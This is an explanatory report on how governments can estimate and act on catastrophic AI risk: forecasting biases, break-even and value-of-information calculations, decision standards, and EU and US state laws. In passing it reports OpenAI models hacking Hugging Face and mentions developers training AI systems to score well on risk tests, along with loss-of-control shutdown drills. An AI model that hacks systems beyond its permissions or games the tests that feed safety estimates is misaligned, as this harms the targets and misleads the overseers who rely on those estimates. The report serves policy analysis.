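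The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is, as it would if someone treated the gap between Greenblatt's Plan A and Plan E as the effect of a treaty. This also happens when governments adopt a policy only if they expect it to work well. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, philh (2024) imagines a law that is equally likely to change an outcome's probability by three or by five percentage points. If the government can tell which and passes the law only when the effect is five points, the forecast given the law will reflect a five-point effect, although the average is four.

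### Asking about forced or random adoption

The simplest remedy is to word the question so that experts can't infer anything else about the world from the law's adoption. A survey could ask about the risk "if a coin toss tomorrow decides that the law passes" rather than "if the law passes". The Delphi study came fairly close to this, because its scenarios stated what governments and companies would do. However, the wording was brief, so an expert who read that governments were making sensible efforts could still have pictured a calmer world with less competition between countries.

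Another remedy is to ask separately about futures with and without warning signs. In the example above, the answers would show the true reductions of ten points and one point. This works only if the organisers think of everything that affects both the law and the danger. They could also ask about a law passed next month and a catastrophe some years later. The catastrophe then couldn't have caused the law, but the law's passage could still be a sign that officials know something alarming.

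A question's wording alone gives forecasters no reason to answer carefully, so some economists prefer markets with real bets. Robin Hanson proposed "futarchy", a system in which governments choose policies by comparing the market's forecasts for each option. When the government picks one option, the market cancels all bets on the others and returns the money, because nobody will learn how those options would have turned out. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that to reward honest forecasts about every option, the government therefore has to give each one some chance of being chosen, including those the forecasts suggest are worse.

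Dynomight shows how a conditional market can favour the worse option when its prices decide which option is chosen. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and cancel the bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but people will pay more for B if they expect someone to discover which way it lands before the market closes. They win if B always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A and they get their money back. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they priced B far above A.

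Hanson agrees in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that such prices are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. Governments can avoid this by deciding immediately after the market sets its price and by letting people with inside knowledge trade. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests rejecting about 5% of accepted proposals at random. That would do less harm than adopting bad proposals at random, and would show what happens when a government doesn't adopt a policy it wanted.

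AI laws usually follow the order of events that Hanson warns against. Years can pass between a forecast and a vote, and incidents in the meantime affect both the danger and the politics. Governments are also unlikely to decide at random whether to reject a treaty on superintelligence. They could more easily randomise smaller decisions, such as which developers to audit first, and forecasters could then bet on what the auditors find.

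Random adoption would also not help with forecasts of extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. *Proxy Forecasting* proposes scoring forecasters on an observable proxy for the consequences of each option, which lets the decision-maker simply pick the best option. For AI, the proxy might be how often testers get past a model's safeguards. Someone would still have to judge how much a change in the proxy affects the risk of catastrophe.

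### Simulating and scoring policies

Two new tools help officials sort through large numbers of proposals. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searched for good combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the policies, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. The 31 policies for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

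The search begins with short stories about a harm. A language model rewrites each story as if a combination of policies were in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings judges how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. The combination's score is:

score = α × perceived reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

Users choose the weights α, β and γ. A genetic algorithm then keeps the combinations of policies that score well, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process to produce several promising sets. With equal weights, these sets contained only a few cheap and popular measures, but they contained many more measures when harm reduction had a greater weight.

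Barnett and colleagues stress that the tool estimates "perceived" rather than actual harm reduction. How well each policy appears to work depends on how the language model rewrites the story. If the model tends to write stories in which rules succeed, every policy will look effective, and the procedure doesn't compare the stories with real events.

The second tool, presented in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), scores how strongly the text of a bill emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Legislators can use the scores to see quickly what hundreds of bills are about, but the scores aren't meant to predict the bills' effects. A bill could score highly on safety because it discusses safety at length, even if it provides no money for enforcement.

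Neither tool estimates the probability of harm with or without a policy, so neither can be used to calculate how much the policy would reduce that probability. But they could help a forecasting panel decide which proposals to ask about.

### What could check the forecasts?

A forecast about a policy is easier to trust if some part of it can turn out wrong. The most obvious test is whether AI incidents become rarer after a law takes effect, which requires measuring both the number of incidents and how much AI is used. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while the use of AI triples, the rate per use has halved.

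Self-driving cars are a rare case with good data, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the distance driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, so one accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Anyone who judged a policy by media reports would have learned almost nothing about how often the cars crashed.

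Abraham and colleagues also looked at deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). After adjusting for media attention and the availability of the tools, they found that reported incidents fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. Later measures, including the EU's AI Act, seemed to have no effect or were followed by an increase. The researchers suggest this is because a platform can control what it hosts, whereas broad laws don't reach anonymous users of free software. Another possible explanation is the warning-sign problem. If governments acted because deepfakes were spreading, incidents could have kept rising even if the laws helped.

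Compliance records show only whether companies obey a law in the areas it covers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. A company can therefore comply fully with a safety law even if its models hack another company.

Laws that start at different times in different places allow a better test, which economists call a natural experiment. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 12 per million uses in a state with a new law, and from 10 to 16 in similar states without one. Comparing the two changes suggests that the law prevented four incidents per million uses, provided the states would otherwise have followed the same trend. A before-and-after comparison in the first state alone would make the law look harmful.

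Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used this method in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* to study 26 states' laws against deceptive AI content in elections. They ran detection software on websites, emails and social media posts from the campaigns of almost 13,000 candidates between 2023 and 2025. In a model that adjusted less strictly for differences between states, candidates under prohibition laws used about 15% more AI content than those under no such law. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared each state with itself before the law and with other states in the same year, and they found no overall effect.

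The researchers did find a small drop in AI content among candidates for federal office, but not among state or municipal candidates, and they do not claim that the laws caused it. When several groups are tested, one may show a drop by chance. Most of the laws ban or require labels for only "materially deceptive" content, often just in the last months before an election. The software counted AI content of every kind, so the laws could have prevented many deceptive videos without changing the total much.

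Laws about the most advanced AI models are harder to test in this way. A developer that changes its model to comply with California's rules will probably sell the same model in every other state. If the law worked, incidents would fall equally everywhere, and a comparison between states would show no effect. Only a few companies develop such models, so an unusually high number of incidents at one of them in a single year could also outweigh the effect of a law.

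Screening rules for synthetic DNA are a better candidate, because they apply to individual orders in the places that adopt them. Before the rules take effect, forecasters could predict what share of suspicious test orders companies would fill, and inspectors could then place such orders in countries with and without the rules. The results would show whether the forecasters had correctly predicted the rules' immediate effect, but not how many epidemics the refused orders would have caused.

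## What standards would make an estimate good enough to act on?

An estimate is good enough when more work on it would be unlikely to change the decision, so analysts need to know the decision before they can judge the estimate. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) advises US regulators to identify the actions they might take before planning how to analyse the uncertainty. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) similarly said, at a conference described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions policymakers care about.

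### The break-even probability

A measure is worth its cost if:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Rearranging this gives the probability at which the measure just breaks even. Suppose the United States is considering a measure that costs $30 billion a year and removes 10% of each year's risk of human extinction from AI. If we count only 330 million American lives, at the usual $10 million each, the loss is $3,300 trillion:

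$30 billion / (10% × $3,300 trillion) ≈ 0.009% a year

In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.005% and 0.04% a year. The measure is worth its cost at the experts' figure but not at the superforecasters', so the government has to judge which is closer to the truth. If the measure cost $3 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.0009%, and the measure would be worth buying at either figure.

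Spreading the risk evenly across years is also an assumption. If all of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk fell within the next 20 years, the yearly risk in that period would be 0.019%, and even the $30 billion measure would pass.

The 10% is also unknown, and it matters just as much. This table shows how the break-even yearly probability changes with it:

| Share of the risk removed | Measure costs $3 billion a year | Measure costs $30 billion a year |
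|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.0009% | 0.009% |
| 50% | 0.0002% | 0.002% |

The dispute between the superforecasters and the experts matters again if the cheap measure removes only 1% of the risk, but it stops mattering if the expensive measure removes half of the risk, because both groups' figures are above 0.002%. If the measure costs $30 billion, someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure should want evidence that it removes at least 18% of the risk, while someone who accepts the experts' figure needs evidence of only a 2.3% reduction.

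### Choosing without an agreed probability

Robust decision-making is a way to choose when people can't agree on the probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it, and water agencies have used it to plan for uncertain rainfall. Analysts test every option against many plausible sets of assumptions instead of finding the best option under one forecast. They look for options that do acceptably under most of those sets, work out what makes each option fail, and redesign the options to avoid those failures.

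Suppose the government can choose the $30 billion measure, a $3 billion measure that would remove 4% of the risk, or neither. Either measure might also fail completely. The table shows the yearly benefit minus the cost, in billions of dollars:

| | Neither | $3 billion measure | $30 billion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 0.04% a year, measures work | 0 | +49.8 | +102 |
| Risk is 0.005% a year, measures work | 0 | +3.6 | −13.5 |
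| Measures fail, whatever the risk | 0 | −3 | −30 |

The $3 billion measure is the robust choice for a government that wants to avoid large losses, because it never loses more than its cost. A government that wants to avoid large regrets would choose the expensive measure instead. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is $30 billion for the expensive measure, $52 billion for the cheap one and $102 billion for doing nothing. Robust decision-making makes the choice less dependent on a contested probability, but someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable.

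It often leads to a plan that can change. For example, the government could start with the cheap measure and commit in advance to expanding it if tests show it works.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models for AI, and these could serve as the sets of assumptions. Weather forecasters combine models using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no track record, so any weights would be guesses. Comparing how the models rank the options is therefore probably more useful than averaging their results.

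### Paying for evidence that could change the choice

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned the answer to a question first. If no possible answer would change the decision, the information has no value for that decision.

Suppose only the $30 billion measure is available. The government considers both risk figures equally likely, and gives the measure an even chance of removing 10% of the risk and an even chance of removing nothing. If it buys the measure without learning more, its average gain is:

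(102 − 13.5 − 30 − 30) / 4 ≈ $7.1 billion a year

If it could first learn which risk figure was right, it would buy the measure only if the risk was high. Its average gain would then be:

0.5 × (102 − 30) / 2 + 0.5 × 0 = $18 billion a year

If it could instead learn whether the measure works, it would buy only if it did:

0.5 × (102 − 13.5) / 2 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ $22.1 billion a year

Learning the risk is therefore worth about $10.9 billion a year, and learning whether the measure works is worth about $15 billion. These are upper limits, since real studies give uncertain answers. Other inputs could reverse the order, but here a government should pay more for a trial of the measure than for a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

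FRI applied a version of this idea to AI when it searched for cruxes in its adversarial collaboration. But a large change in a forecast doesn't always change a decision. The $30 billion measure breaks even at a risk of about 0.7% by 2100. The participant in FRI's example would move from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, depending on how the crux is resolved, and should support the measure in both cases.

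### How much analysis does a decision need?

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, described six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty. Existing work on AI includes examples of all of them:

| Level | What the analyst produces | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards and ways to fail | SaferAI's 560 combinations of attacker, target and method |
| 1 | The worst case | AI kills everyone |
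| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The highest failure rate consistent with a clean set of tests |
| 3 | A best estimate | The 5% median in Grace's survey |
| 4 | A full probability distribution | SaferAI's simulations of yearly damage |
| 5 | Several distributions, showing how experts or models disagree | The interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, run with different reviewers' numbers |

Higher levels of analysis cost more and are not always necessary. If a safeguard is almost free, knowing that a hazard exists may be enough to justify it. A worst-case estimate is a poor guide to expensive choices because it doesn't show how likely that case is, and someone can usually imagine a worse one.

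Upper bounds can make comparisons between risks unreliable. If an analyst doubles the best estimate at each of five steps to be safe, the final figure is 32 times the best estimate, whereas a risk with only two steps ends up at four times its best estimate. Such bounds may still be acceptable for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

The $30 billion measure needs Level 5. At Level 4, an analyst who gives equal weight to the superforecasters' and experts' figures gets an average risk of about 0.02% a year, which is above the break-even point even though one of the two groups would reject the measure.

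### What earthquake and climate scientists do

Seismologists face some of the same difficulties. Nuclear plants must withstand earthquakes so rare that local records may not include one, and experts disagree about which models to use. In the 1980s, two large studies of nuclear sites in the eastern United States produced very different estimates of the hazard. Government agencies and the electricity industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which concluded in 1997 that many of the problems with such studies come from how they are carried out rather than from the science.

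The committee's most demanding procedures separate roles that AI surveys combine. Resource experts present the data, and proponents argue for particular models. Evaluators then question both and build a distribution that represents the full range of technically defensible views, not just their own. A separate panel reviews the process while there is still time to correct it.

In an AI version of this procedure, a worried researcher and a sceptical superforecaster would each argue their case, and evaluators would have to represent both. The result might be a distribution with two peaks, which would be more informative than a compromise that neither side believes. The results would still depend partly on method. For a recent seismic hazard map of Italy, weighting the parts of each model gave different results from asking experts how confident they were in the overall frequency.

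The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and rates its confidence in findings by the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Where it can, it also gives a likelihood in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Such words are much vaguer in ordinary use. Tetlock told the conference at Harvard Kennedy School that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

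Some participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling wanted a body like the IPCC for AI, which would compare independently built models and publish an overall assessment. Jackson and colleagues note that the IPCC works by consensus, which lets governments that prefer cautious conclusions pressure it, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change compared with the upper range of projections. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies with products to sell. A smaller panel might work faster but have more trouble winning trust or getting access to companies' data.

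### Eight standards

These practices, and the failures of earlier estimates, suggest eight standards for an estimate that a government could use to justify an expensive decision.

| Standard | An estimate that meets it | An estimate that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome and date | Carlsmith's, for 2070 | Grace's basic survey question, which has no deadline |
| Published structure and inputs | Carlsmith's original 5% | Anthropic's "low" rating, because outsiders cannot see all the evidence |
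| Ranges and sensitivity analysis | The interactive version of Carlsmith's argument | Survey medians reported alone |
| Ignorance reported separately | Uuk and colleagues' evidence grades, though these are not probabilities | The tournament's 0.38% and 3% |
| Independent replication | METR's tests of Anthropic's models, in part | SaferAI's eight models that rely on simulated experts |
| Review by opponents | The forecasts in FRI's adversarial collaboration | Survey answers given in 15 minutes |
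| Near-term predictions that could fail | SaferAI's cybercrime models | Carlsmith's, because its deadline is 2070 |
| Scheduled updating | The AI Futures Project's timelines | The tournament's forecasts from 2022 |

None of these estimates meets all eight. SaferAI's cybercrime models probably come closest, but the damage they cover is far below a catastrophe.

An estimate needs a defined outcome and date because the break-even formula requires a loss and a probability for the same event over the same period. If the inputs are published, a reader who disagrees with one number can replace it and see how the estimate changes. Readers cannot do this with Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%. Some inputs are too dangerous to publish, such as the weakest point in a defence against biological attack. Participants in the workshop suggested publishing a model's structure and showing the sensitive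 numbers only to trusted technical bodies.

Sensitivity analysis should show which inputs could change the decision, not just which ones change the total. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the most important inputs rank in the same order when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is at least consistent, and decision-makers know where better evidence would help most.

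Analysts should report how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance, because research can reduce only that part. A government that knows how large that part is can better judge whether a study is worth its cost.

A team replicating an estimate should start with the same question and evidence as the first team, but without its answer. Either of the two seismic studies would have looked more reliable if nobody had done the other, which is why replication is worth paying for. Asking the same experts again, or using a language model trained on their papers, is a much weaker check.

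Reviewers should include people who expect the estimate to be wrong, because friendly reviewers may share its assumptions. Reviewers should also be independent of the organisation that made the estimate. Workshop participants thought that nobody who sells services to an AI developer should later audit it, and the paper suggests studying whether evaluators could be assigned at random.

Near-term predictions are useful for testing a model only if its critics expect something different. If the model gives an event an 80% chance and critics give it 20%, its happening favours the model by 4 to 1. If critics give it 75%, the same event favours the model by only 1.07 to 1, so it barely tests the model. A model's builders should ask critics for their own predictions before announcing a success.

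Finally, forecasters should revise estimates on fixed dates and whenever an important assumption fails, as the workshop participants recommended. For example, AI matched expert virologists years earlier than most participants in FRI's biosecurity survey had expected. Forecasters with a list of their assumptions would have seen which forecasts needed revising.

Cheap, reversible decisions need fewer of these checks. For the $3 billion measure that removes 10% of the risk, a defined outcome and a credible lower bound would be enough, provided there was good evidence for the 10%. A decision to ban a technology or release a possibly dangerous system should meet all eight checks, because mistakes would be expensive or permanent.

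### What the law demands

The most detailed rules on method are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models must write scenarios for each major risk, model how it could occur, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Their methods must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

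That definition does not specify a method. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Companies must include a safety margin for errors in their assessments and failures of their safeguards, but the code does not set the margin's size.

Other parts of the code come closer to the eight standards. Companies must explain their uncertainties and assumptions, and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for a model's safety. They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. If a company publishes this estimate, outsiders have a near-term prediction to check. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

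The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes three criteria to fill the gap in the definition of "state of the art". A method should be available for companies to use, its costs should be proportionate to its benefits, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The Future Society wants the EU's AI Office to keep a register of methods that qualify. The register would settle which methods companies had to use, but it would not provide the missing data on catastrophes.

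The American state laws say less about method:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Required method for estimating catastrophic risk | None | None | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the California Legislature. The definition of that risk sets a threshold for deaths and damage but not for probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, so one company could treat a 0.01% risk as material and another could ignore it.

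New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report serious safety incidents. Those reports could eventually provide data for risk models, but they are not estimates of risk.

Illinois has gone furthest on independent checking. Large developers will need a yearly audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

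Accountants have such standards because they have spent generations checking company finances, but nobody has equivalent standards for the probability that an AI model causes a catastrophe. The audits also check compliance with the law, so a company could pass by following a framework that relies on a poor estimate. The audits will still help find companies that ignore their own rules. The law separately prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith.

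*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a stricter system that borrows from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Developers would have to build risk models that account for links between steps, and independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with a limit set in advance before certifying an AI system for use.

### False precision and gaming

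A numerical standard can make guesses look like measurements. A risk reported as 0.0087% seems more scientific than one reported as "low", even if both estimates come from the same conversation among five employees.

Numbers also give companies something to aim for. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.01% and a company's model has seven inputs that multiply to 0.02%. If the company shades each input down by 10%, the total becomes:

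0.02% × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.0096%

The company now passes, though each change on its own would look reasonable to an expert. It could also pick favourable experts, leave out a scenario, or train its AI system to do well on the tests that supply the inputs.

The reply is that words are even easier to game. Critics can rarely prove a company wrong for calling a risk "low", but if they can see the seven inputs to a numerical estimate, they may notice that all of them lean the same way. Tetlock thinks high-status forecasters similarly avoid explicit numbers because they have little to gain from being right and could lose status by being wrong.

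That reply works only if the critic can see the inputs and has the time and skill to check them. A regulator could make gaming harder by having independent experts supply the most influential inputs, and by requiring the upper end of the company's range, instead of its best guess, to fall below the limit. To avoid false precision, an analyst who can't tell 0.005% from 0.02% should report "between one in 20,000 and one in 5,000", so the regulator can see that the limit of one in 10,000 lies inside the range.

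Companies that report risks honestly also need protection. If a developer publishes a high estimate and a disaster follows, the report could be used against it in court, which gives it a reason not to investigate risks thoroughly. Participants in the workshop suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. They also cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

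The objection is strongest for loss of control, where most inputs would be guesses and a precise limit would mainly test how well a company can argue. Regulators don't have to rely on a probability in that case. Every industry examined in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* combines probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely an accident seems. An AI regulator could require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model within a set time, and test this with unannounced drills. Guarantees about a model's own behaviour would be harder to obtain, because developers don't yet understand a model's internal workings well enough to prove what it will do.
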